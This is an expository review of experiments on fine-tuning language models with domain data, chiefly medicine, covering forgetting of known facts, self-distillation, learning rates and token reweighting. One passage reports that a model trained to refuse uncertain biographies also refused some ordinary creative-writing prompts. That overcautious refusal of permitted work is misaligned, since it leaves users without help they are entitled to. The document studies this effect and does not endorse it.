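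The favourable evidence depends heavily on MedGemma. Warner and colleagues, Buskila, Ha and colleagues, and Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues all found that it outperformed Gemma, and their agreement makes the advantage credible. But all four tested the same family of models, and results for other new specialist models are mixed. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand medical questions can't count on matching MedGemma's gains.

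Reinforcement learning might explain some of the improvement in newer models, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Baichuan-M2's advantage could come from learning to reason, from learning medicine, or from both. Reasoning training doesn't always help. Warner and colleagues found that in the Ministral family of general models, the reasoning versions did worse than the ordinary ones on almost all the medical benchmarks.

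Overlap between training and testing could also make newer specialists look better. MedQA comes with about 10,000 public training questions that developers are free to use. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a specialist built from Google's Gemma 4, lists separate teacher models trained by reinforcement learning on MedQA and MedMCQA questions. This is legitimate if the test questions are kept apart, but a model trained on an exam's questions will probably improve more on that exam than on the work of a doctor.

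Overlap could have inflated some of MedGemma's results in the same way. Buskila acknowledges that either model may have seen MedQA questions in pre-training, and 52 of the 63 HIV questions came from licensing exam material. MedGemma's least certain lead was on meta-analyses, where overlap is a less likely explanation because the model had to write a conclusion instead of picking an option.

Differences in format probably account for much of the older specialist models' poor performance. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, asked models which part of the brain a patient's seizures came from. They then added similar solved cases to the prompt and shuffled the order of the options. Accuracy fell by 18 points for the smaller OpenBioLLM and by 9 for the smaller Med42-v2, while it rose by 8 for the general Mistral model. The share of outputs that fully met the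 format rules fell from 82% to 36% for OpenBioLLM and from 97% to 72% for Med42-v2.

Yuan and colleagues didn't test either specialist's starting model, so the medical training may not have caused the sensitivity to prompts. But a model this sensitive can perform well in one study and badly in another even if its knowledge is the same.

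## Training experiments with known and unknown facts

Small experiments can test whether prompt-response pairs teach a model new facts, because the researchers check what the model knows before training and choose which facts to add. Researchers can't tell this from released specialist models, because most of their developers combined several kinds of training. The experiments show that pairs can teach new facts, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on unfamiliar facts also makes the model lose facts it already had and guess more often when it doesn't know the answer.

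### Sorting facts by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a model each factual question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the questions into four groups. Later teams have reused this method.

| Group | The model's answers before fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Highly known | Right whichever examples are in the prompt |
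| Maybe known | Right with some sets of examples and wrong with others |
| Weakly known | Never right as the model's first choice, but sometimes right when it samples answers at random |
| Unknown | Never right |

The worked examples show the model what form of answer to give, so a wrong answer is better evidence of missing knowledge than in the tests of ChatGPT imitators, where a model could lose marks for replying in a paragraph.

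Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on questions left out of training. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, so the unknown facts did little harm early in training. As the model learned them, it began to miss questions it had previously answered correctly, and the damage grew with the share of unknown facts. The model also got worse on kinds of fact that weren't in the training data. Stopping the training early, removing the unknown facts, or changing their answers to "I don't know" all reduced the harm. The team tested only one model.

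### Learning new facts and losing old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three other models and looked for the cause. They did most of the work on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. The questions asked for a country's capital, the country a place is in, or the language or origin of a creative work.

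The training set had 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. The model already had the known facts, so its accuracy on them shows whether it has learned the answer format, while its accuracy on the unknown ones shows whether it has learned new facts. Kaplan and colleagues also kept a separate set of highly known facts out of training, and accuracy on these shows whether the model is keeping its old knowledge.

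In the first one or two epochs (passes through the training data), the model learned the format. It answered nearly all the known training questions correctly and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stopped falling when the model had no more unknown facts to learn.

When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts only, its accuracy on the held-out facts stayed high and ended at 95.8%. This is strong evidence that the new facts caused the loss, rather than learning to answer questions. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, had the same problem. Both ended 11 to 12 points lower on the held-out facts than after training on known facts only.

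The model lost even more of the facts it knew less securely. Its accuracy on held-out "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43%. A general model's knowledge of rare diseases or minor court rulings is probably of this kind, so a specialist developer's model may lose more accuracy than the 15-point figure suggests.

Training only on well-known facts also cut accuracy on "weakly known" facts, from about 16% to between 4% and 5%, whereas training on the mixture left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training a model to recall well-known facts may make weakly known ones harder for it to recall.

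### Training only the attention layers

A language model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research had linked feed-forward layers to storing facts, so Kaplan and colleagues tried training one kind of layer while freezing the other.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
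|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the answer format and left its old facts almost intact, but taught it almost none of the new ones. This method would suit a hospital that wants a model to write letters in its house style and doesn't need it to learn new medical facts.

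The number of trained weights doesn't seem to explain the result. LoRA at rank 16 trains few weights, spread across all the layers, yet the model still learned about 95% of the new facts and scored 81.4% on the held-out ones. Training only some of the matrices in the feed-forward layers gave results in between. In one such run, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and scored 88.3% on the old ones. The model lost more old facts when it learned more new ones, whichever weights Kaplan and colleagues trained.

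Freezing the feed-forward layers was not enough to protect the two larger models. To protect them equally well, the team had to freeze everything except one type of matrix in the attention layers.

### Self-distillation

A developer who does want to add facts needs a different remedy. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model for drifting away from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. The loss is

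loss = L_task + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ model in training)

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(token) × log [q(token) / p(token)]

Here q is the frozen copy's probability for a token, p is the probability from the model being trained, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty.

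For example, the training data might include the question of which country Turin is in. The frozen copy gives Italy a probability of 0.90, Greece 0.02 and everything else 0.08. After learning many new facts about places in Greece, the model in training gives Italy 0.60, Greece 0.30 and everything else 0.10. Treating "everything else" as one option, the KL is

0.90 × log(0.90/0.60) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.30) + 0.08 × log(0.08/0.10) = 0.29

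and training now pushes the model back towards Italy as well as towards the new facts.

The penalty also applies to the new facts, where it works against the ordinary loss. In the simplest version of the formula, with λ = 1, the total loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the frozen copy's probabilities and the example's answer, which counts as a probability of 1. If the copy gave the new answer a probability of 0.10, the trained model would give it (1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55. This makes the new answer the model's first choice, but training doesn't raise its probability any further. Kaplan and colleagues also sharpened the model's and the copy's probabilities before comparing them, which changes the exact figure.

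The team trained the model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the answer format, then froze the copy. When they instead froze it before any fine-tuning, the model learned new facts much more slowly and did worse on the old ones. A weaker penalty led to more forgetting, and a stronger one delayed the learning of new facts.

With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak, to 90.8%, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. The methods that restrict the weights directly all did much worse on the held-out facts. The best of them, LoRA at rank 64, left the model at 83.4%, and penalising every change in the weights left it at 80.9%. Self-distillation instead limits how much the model's answers change, but it requires a second copy of the model to process every training example.

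### Why the model loses old facts

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. SFT trains the model to answer every question, so it may learn to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact. The model may also have limited capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts about similar things, because the model stores them in overlapping ways.

To separate these explanations, the team taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the cause were a habit of answering, both kinds of label should do the same damage. If it were limited capacity, the damage should grow with the number of facts, whatever the labels. Name-like labels should do more damage than random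 identifiers only if the cause were interference.

The model learned all the new facts, whether the invented places had name-like labels or random identifiers. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points, whether the model learned a thousand facts or a million. The team also made labels that were partly name-like and partly random, and taught the model 10,000 places with each kind of label. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

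| Label of the new place | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two parts randomised | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part randomised | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the order. The network represents each place as a list of numbers, and learning a fact links that list to an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score for Greece when the question is about Bergadena, but it also changes the score for every place with a similar list:

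change in Greece's score for Milan ≈ learning rate × push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The model gets Milan wrong once the score for Greece overtakes the score for Italy. Facts whose right answer has only a small lead should therefore be lost first, which fits the larger losses among "maybe known" facts. Kaplan and colleagues say that their account predicts the order of the losses but not their size. Name-like labels are about 1.6 times as similar to real cities as random identifiers are, but accuracy falls about five times as much with them.

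The experiment makes limited capacity an unlikely cause, at least up to a million facts. It is weaker evidence against a habit of answering, because a model could learn to answer freely about strange identifiers without doing the same for ordinary names. The experiment also tests only questions whose answers the model used to know, while a habit of answering would do most harm on questions it never could answer.

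Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar effect in the wording of questions. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study, and taught a small model the facts about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on the birth years of unfamiliar people and the other three kinds of fact about familiar people. Its accuracy on the birth years of familiar people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while its accuracy on the other kinds of fact hardly changed.

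In tests on reasoning questions, the harm spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that shared most of their words with the training questions but asked for something different, compared with 6.7% on questions that asked for the same thing in different words.

Dang and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention. After training on unfamiliar people, the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering and relied more on the surrounding words. Making familiar people the final 20% of the training data restored most of the attention to names and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on familiar people. Shuffling the same data worked less well.

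Medicine may be especially prone to this kind of interference because drug names share syllables, though neither team tested drug names. Atenolol and metoprolol are much more alike than Bergadena and Milan, so training a model on a new drug in the same family could make it less accurate about the older ones.

### An ordinary instruction dataset

Half the facts in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment were unknown to the model, a far higher share than in most instruction data. The team therefore also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. For 200 AlpacaEval instructions, an AI judge compared the model's answers with reference answers. The team also wrote factual questions based on Alpaca's contents and tracked the model's accuracy on those that were highly known at the start.

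| Training | Answers the judge preferred | Accuracy on known facts | Change from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

Ordinary SFT made the answers much more appealing to the judge while the model lost facts, so the preference score alone would not have revealed the loss. Factual accuracy was just 2.6 points lower after training than before, and part of that fall could be chance because the test had fewer than 1,000 questions. The base model probably lost marks for the form of its answers, so learning the format raised its score and hid some of the later forgetting.

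Ordinary instruction tuning therefore seems to make a small model lose some facts, though far fewer than training on thousands of unfamiliar facts does. The two remedies kept accuracy above the base model's. Self-distillation had no clear effect on answer quality, since it led ordinary SFT by only about four instructions out of 200.

### Answers the model cannot back up

SFT can cause hallucinations by making a model lose old facts. It may also teach the model to make claims up if the training answers are full of claims the model can't recall. As described earlier, Becker and colleagues removed such claims from the training answers, which made the model's biographies more accurate but led it to refuse about half of the requests.

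To decide which claims to remove, they had an AI model write five questions about each one, and the base model answered each question twice. They kept a claim if at least two questions got an answer that agreed with it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims passed, so the original answers were mostly within the model's knowledge, but the remaining fifth was enough to make a large difference.

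In that comparison, removing claims also turned some of the training answers into refusals, so two things changed at once. In a further test, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of factual claims that the base model could recall. Every version used the same prompts and had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

| Claims in training answers that the model could recall | Refusals, out of 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
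|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. The ordinary answers in its training data contained only facts it could recall, so being unable to recall a fact was a reliable sign that it should refuse. In the other two datasets, many ordinary answers contained facts the model could not recall, which probably trained it to answer anyway. Making half of the claims unknown reduced refusals almost as much as making all of them unknown.

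The test used one base model and one dataset, and the answers with only known claims were also longer. Some of the improvement in accuracy comes from the model refusing to write certain biographies. In the main experiment, Becker and colleagues found that almost all refusals were about people on whom the ordinary model had made things up. Leaving those people out raises the share of supported claims even if the remaining biographies are no better.

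The model trained on known claims correctly refused 79.1% of one set of unanswerable questions about invented things, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary model. But it also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, the instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

Training after SFT can make a model similarly cautious without losing as many facts. Becker and colleagues tested three stages of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 chat model on the same biographies. It refused 9 after SFT, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning, while the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. The number of supported claims also rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860.

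Another option is to leave the doubtful claims in the data and change the loss. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) added a penalty for being too confident about tokens in poorly supported claims. The penalty made models more accurate on factual tests without much harm to general ability, as long as it was weak. This could suit a medical dataset in which deleting every doubtful claim would leave answers with too little detail to be useful.

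### Learning a fact well enough to use it

A model can repeat a new fact and still fail to use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated a single statement of the fact in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

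They then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained on the repeated statement often restated the fact without answering the question. Counting those replies as correct would have raised their scores by 26 to 28 points. For models trained on varied examples, it would have added only 3 or 4. Training longer on the repeated statement didn't help. Varied questions that asked only for the fact itself helped almost as much as the full mixture, so the models didn't need to see the fact applied.

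O'Neill and colleagues also taught a 4-billion-weight model 20 facts one after another. At the end, the model answered 46% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly if all the training had used varied examples, and 1% if all of it had used repeated statements. In a separate test with ten later facts, the model kept 44% to 48% accuracy on an earlier fact when the team taught the later ones with varied examples, and 8% to 9% when the team taught them with repeated statements. How the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference.

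Facts that the model could no longer use sometimes remained in its weights. When the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements, the fact's original statement typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Some apparent forgetting is therefore a failure of recall, and the same may be true of the lost facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

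The practical lesson for developers is to write many different pairs about each fact. But 46% is a poor result after only 20 facts. Most of these facts contradicted what the model had already learned, which may make them harder to retain than a new fact, such as the dose of a newly approved drug.

### Continued pre-training as an alternative

The usual alternative to prompt-response pairs is continued pre-training on plain documents. It does not guarantee success, and developers differ on how much of it to do. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the scientific model Intern-S1 had continued pre-training on 5 trillion tokens, while MedGemma had no text-only continued pre-training. The paper also describes an earlier study in which adding question-answer pairs to pre-training helped a model memorise facts that the pairs didn't cover, but adding them during instruction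 tuning did not.

In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ten datasets until the loss stopped falling, then tested them on the same examples in multiple-choice form. On average, the models still consistently got 15.3% of the examples wrong. One reason was that the base model lacked the background knowledge, and the researchers tried continued pre-training as a remedy.

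Where the model lacked knowledge, the team collected about 20 documents on each unfamiliar subject, mixed them with four times as much general text, and trained the base model on the mixture. Missing knowledge was one of five causes the team identified, another being contradictory training examples, and no single remedy fixed them all.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, found that continued pre-training alone improved accuracy only slightly. They tested three older models with 7 billion weights each on four-option questions about events from 2024, after the models' training data ended. Continued pre-training on Wikipedia's accounts of the events raised the Llama 2 base model's accuracy from 27.8% to 32.9% (guessing would score 25%). SFT raised it to 83.2%, more than retrieval did.

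The comparison favoured SFT because its training questions covered the same events as the test questions and used the same multiple-choice format. The SFT model also had an added component for choosing between the options. Some of its 83.2% score must come from learning new facts, but some probably comes from practice with this type of test.

The small gain from continued pre-training may be due to a lack of variety in the training text. Yang and colleagues trained on a single source for 20 epochs, whereas Xue and colleagues gathered many documents on each subject. O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that models learn a fact better from twenty different descriptions than from one description repeated twenty times.

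A model that knows the facts may still do poorly at real work. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on the manuals for JP1, a Hitachi software product, and then on 12,305 question-answer pairs made from them. They tested it on ten customer questions that the service desk had passed on to experts. Without any documents in the prompt, it did as well as the original model with the relevant facts supplied, so it had learned to recall what it needed. But only 39% of its answers were correct. It did much better when the prompt also contained the conclusions to draw from the facts, which suggests that its main weakness was reasoning. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate.

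Continued pre-training can also make a model forget facts it already knew. When Dang and colleagues trained on their invented people with a pre-training loss, training on unfamiliar birth years cut accuracy on familiar ones from 65.5% to 56.0% in a run with few weight updates. In a run with many more updates, accuracy was 41.9% after training on familiar birth years and 1.9% after training on unfamiliar ones. Their text consisted of questions and answers, so ordinary medical documents might do less harm. A developer who switches from question-answer pairs to documents still has to check which facts the model has lost.

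## Training experiments within and across domains

Fine-tuning on one field's questions and answers usually makes a model score much higher in that field and lower elsewhere. Researchers can measure both effects by testing a model before and after training it on a known dataset. Their experiments suggest that the gain spreads to related specialties, and that a smaller learning rate avoids much of the loss.

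### Gains in finance, medicine and law

In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, on three tasks. FinQA consists of questions about company reports, which the model answers by writing a short program that does the calculation. To find the percentage increase in revenue from $80 million to $100 million, for example, the program should subtract 80 from 100 and divide the result by 80. Software runs the program and checks its answer. MedMCQA consists of medical exam questions with four options. In CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a court case and picks the fitting holding (a statement of the legal point that a court decided) from five options.

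The team also averaged the model's scores on three general tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene).

| Task | Training examples | Task score before | Task score after SFT | General score before | General score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 6,251 | 34.2 | 61.5 | 57.8 | 50.4 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 182,822 | 63.2 | 75.8 | 58.1 | 51.7 |
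| CaseHOLD (law) | 45,000 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 59.3 | 53.5 |

FinQA had the fewest training examples and the largest gain, at 27 points. When tested before training, the model had to write programs in an unfamiliar notation without worked examples, and a program with a misplaced bracket scored zero. Some of the gain therefore probably came from learning the notation. The medical and legal tasks require only a single letter as the answer, so learning the format is a less likely explanation for their gains of almost 13 points.

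The medical figures need some caution. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, point out that the correct answers to MedMCQA's test questions are not public, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they marked responses. The untrained model's general score also varies by 1.5 points between tasks, although the model is the same. The falls of 5.8 to 7.4 points after training are much larger than this variation.

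### Clinical tasks that gain most

Fine-tuning works especially well when the answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to find it and write it in a fixed form. Pathologists describe tumours partly in prose, but hospitals also want the same information in standard fields, such as the tumour's size or which side of the body it came from. In *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models*, Rajaganapathy, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used 7,774 Mayo Clinic reports to train and test models on filling in 22 such fields. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 raised its median BERTScore, which measures similarity to the pathologist's entry, from 0.68 to 1.00.

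A score of 1.00 means a perfect match, so at least half of the entries were right. But when people checked the entries by hand, they found only 77% correct on average. An entry that says "left" where the pathologist wrote "right" is wrong but still gets a generous similarity score. Accuracy also varied widely between fields. On those with a fixed set of options, it ranged from 51.3% to 97.6%, counting rare answers as heavily as common ones.

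Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of clinical task in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on each task, then trained the fine-tuned models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). F1 combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

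| Task | Measure | Llama 3: before | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Mistral: before | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary infection | F1 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Answer exam questions without options | Accuracy | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summarise a discharge note | Grade, 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Decide who answers a patient's message | F1 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
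| Decide whether the message is urgent | F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

(The paper gives two different figures for Mistral's SFT score on who should answer a message.)

The infection task had a strict rule that the patient must have both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. Three hundred examples were enough to teach the model this rule almost perfectly, though a rule that short would also fit in a prompt. Sorting patients' messages hardly improved with SFT, even with 1,300 examples. One physician had decided which messages were urgent, using criteria that called for judgement.

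Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, while DPO leads to deeper comprehension because it also shows the model wrong answers. The message tasks make this hard to believe because each had only two possible labels. The right label already identified the wrong one, so the rejected answers gave the model no new information. DPO's advantage on these tasks must have come from how its loss uses the examples.

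Two of the other gains are also hard to interpret. Before SFT, Llama 3 scored 7% on the exam questions, well behind Mistral, although Yan and colleagues found a slightly newer Llama far ahead of the same Mistral on similar multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 may have lost marks for how it answered. If so, SFT would have improved how it answered more than its medical knowledge. For the summaries, GPT-4 both wrote the training examples and graded the results, so a model could gain marks by sounding like GPT-4.

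### Training on one medical specialty

Yan and colleagues tested whether the best model for a medical specialty is one trained on that specialty. They sorted about 24,000 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA into 15 specialties. They then used LoRA to fine-tune eight models separately on each of the six most common specialties, and tested every version on all six. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

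| Training questions | Cardiology test | Neurology test | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 66.8 | 65.5 |
| Cardiology | 69.3 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| Neurology | 69.9 | 76.9 | 72.8 |
| Infectious diseases | 65.8 | 72.5 | 69.3 |
| Obstetrics | 69.8 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| All six specialties | 72.9 | 77.8 | 75.1 |

The model trained on neurology scored 69.9% on cardiology, just ahead of the model trained on cardiology itself. Yan and colleagues call this surprising, but the cardiology test had only 80 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its score on 80 questions is

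√(0.7 × 0.3 / 80) = 0.051

or about 5 points. The 0.6-point gap between the two models amounts to half a question.

Yan and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order, making 400 entries. This guards against a model that tends to choose option A, but it adds no new cardiology questions. A model that hasn't learned how to treat an irregular heartbeat will probably get all five versions of a question about it wrong. The comparison therefore shows no detectable advantage for training on the matching specialty, but it isn't evidence that neurology questions are better training for cardiology.

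Across the six tests, Llama 3.1 averaged 71.3% when the training and test specialties matched and 71.6% when they didn't, so matching made no visible difference. Across all eight models, the average was about one percentage point higher when the specialties matched. More than half of that gain came from one older model, the first version of Mistral 7B, which averaged 49.8% with matching specialties and 45.5% without.

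Yan and colleagues also report that a model trained on a different specialty came first in about 70% of cases. Six versions competed on each test, so the matching version would come first about 17% of the time if specialty made no difference. It came first about 30% of the time. This is only a hint of a small specialty effect, because the eight models all answered the same questions. Such an effect would also be hard to detect because GPT-3.5 assigned the specialty labels, and about 9% of a checked sample were wrong.

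The gain from medical training in general is much clearer for Llama 3.1, whose average score rose by 4 to 7 points whichever specialty it was trained on. But both Llama 2 models got worse on average after training on any single specialty, with the smaller one falling from 37.7% to between 30.7% and 33.6%.

### A shift towards medicine

Yan and colleagues collected the medical terms in the test questions and measured the probability each model assigned to them, to find out what the models had learned. In Llama 3.1, training on any of the six specialties raised the probability of terms from all six. Training a model on sociology, public relations and security studies lowered the probability of the medical terms. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly shifted the models towards medicine in general and added little knowledge of a specialty.

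In the published figures for a newer Mistral model, cardiology terms became about 5% more probable after training on cardiology, 17% more probable after training on infectious diseases, and 40% less probable after training on social science. Training on obstetrics made them slightly less probable. Medical training therefore had little effect on this model compared with training on social science.

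Term probabilities are also indirect evidence of knowledge. A model can assign a higher probability to "ibuprofen" in a question about warfarin without having learned that the two drugs interact. Yan and colleagues report the social-science model's term probabilities but not its medical accuracy, which would have been a better test. That model's training questions were multiple-choice too, so if it had also improved on cardiology, exam practice would explain part of the gain.

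### Losses in other skills

Li and colleagues' models lost 6 to 7 points on general tests, but other experiments have found anything from almost no loss to a collapse. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 points in general abilities such as following instructions and understanding other languages. Such a loss can also hurt performance on the task the model was trained for. One test in the paper, MathIF, combines a mathematics problem with a condition, such as writing only in lower-case letters, so a model that has become better at mathematics but worse at following instructions may still fail.

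The choice of general tests explains some of the variation. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), training a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the Galician language cut its MMLU score by 10.4 points and its IFEval score by 25.1. Much of IFEval tests the form of an answer, which fine-tuning changes easily. Li and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests, so they may not have measured the skills most at risk.

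Losses also differ between subjects. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model trained on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems. The model's performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by 12.0% in engineering, 3.7% in law, 1.1% in health and 0.1% in business. Even its mathematics performance fell by 0.9%. A developer who checks only the average could miss a large loss in a subject users care about.

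### A smaller learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, noticed that many studies reporting severe losses in general capabilities had used large learning rates, which change the model more at each training step. They tested whether smaller rates would do less harm by training three instruction-tuned models on about 10,000 worked solutions from MedCalc-Bench, the set of clinical calculations described earlier. The general score is the average of scores on IFEval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming problems).

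| Model | Clinical calculation: rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | General score: rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

With the smaller learning rate, the models scored 2.4 points lower on clinical calculation and 31 points higher on the general tests than with the larger one. Gemma scored slightly higher on clinical calculation and 41 points higher on the general tests. A hospital that had fine-tuned Gemma at the larger rate would have had a model that had lost most of its ability to follow instructions or solve simple problems, with no gain in clinical calculation over the smaller rate.

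Lin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Under certain assumptions, the general loss from fine-tuning is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where Δ is the improvement on the new task, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. For a fixed improvement, smaller steps shrink the second term. Roughly speaking, each step follows the best direction from where the model stands now, and a long step carries on in that direction after it has stopped being the best one. The first term doesn't depend on step size, so even tiny steps may do some damage. The formula also limits only how much worse the model can get at predicting general text. It doesn't predict a score on a particular test.

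A second result is that the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of hard tokens (those to which the model gives a low probability) in each example, so four times as many would halve it. This fits another of the team's experiments, in which models judged whether a product in an online shop matched a customer's search. The larger learning rate did little extra harm there when the training answers contained only the label, with no reasoning.

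A smaller learning rate can noticeably reduce the gains from fine-tuning. In the Galician experiment, judges preferred the model fine-tuned at the ordinary rate to its starting model 89.0% of the time, counting ties as half. A smaller rate cut the average loss in general ability from 14.3 points to 0.7, but the preference rate fell to 77.5%. For a second model in the same experiment, the preference rate fell by only three points. Some models may need larger changes to learn a language than to learn to use a set of medical formulas.

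### Giving hard tokens less weight

Lin and colleagues also found that the models already gave most tokens in the training answers a probability close to 1. The exceptions were often medical details, such as the factor for converting an opioid dose into an equivalent dose of morphine, or places where the answer's style was unfamiliar. Ordinary SFT makes its largest updates on these tokens.

Their method, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), reduces that push. It multiplies each token's loss by a weight

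w = p^(1/τ)

where p is the model's current probability for the token and τ controls how sharply the weights fall as p gets smaller. The method sets τ from the median loss in each batch and never lets a weight fall below a chosen minimum.

In the earlier warfarin example, the median loss of the three tokens was 0.69. Using that as τ, and ignoring the minimum, gives these results:

| Token | Probability | Ordinary push (1 − p) | TALR weight | Push with TALR |
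|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| paracetamol | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| instead | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

"Paracetamol" goes from having the strongest influence on training to having the weakest. The program recalculates the weights at every step, so if the model gradually assigns "paracetamol" a higher probability, the word's weight rises too. The model learns the easy parts of an answer before the hard parts.

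The obvious worry is that the hard tokens contain the medicine. The results bear this out to some extent.

| Training | Clinical calculation | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, larger rate | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| TALR, larger rate | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary loss, smaller rate | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| TALR, smaller rate | 50.1 | 71.7 |

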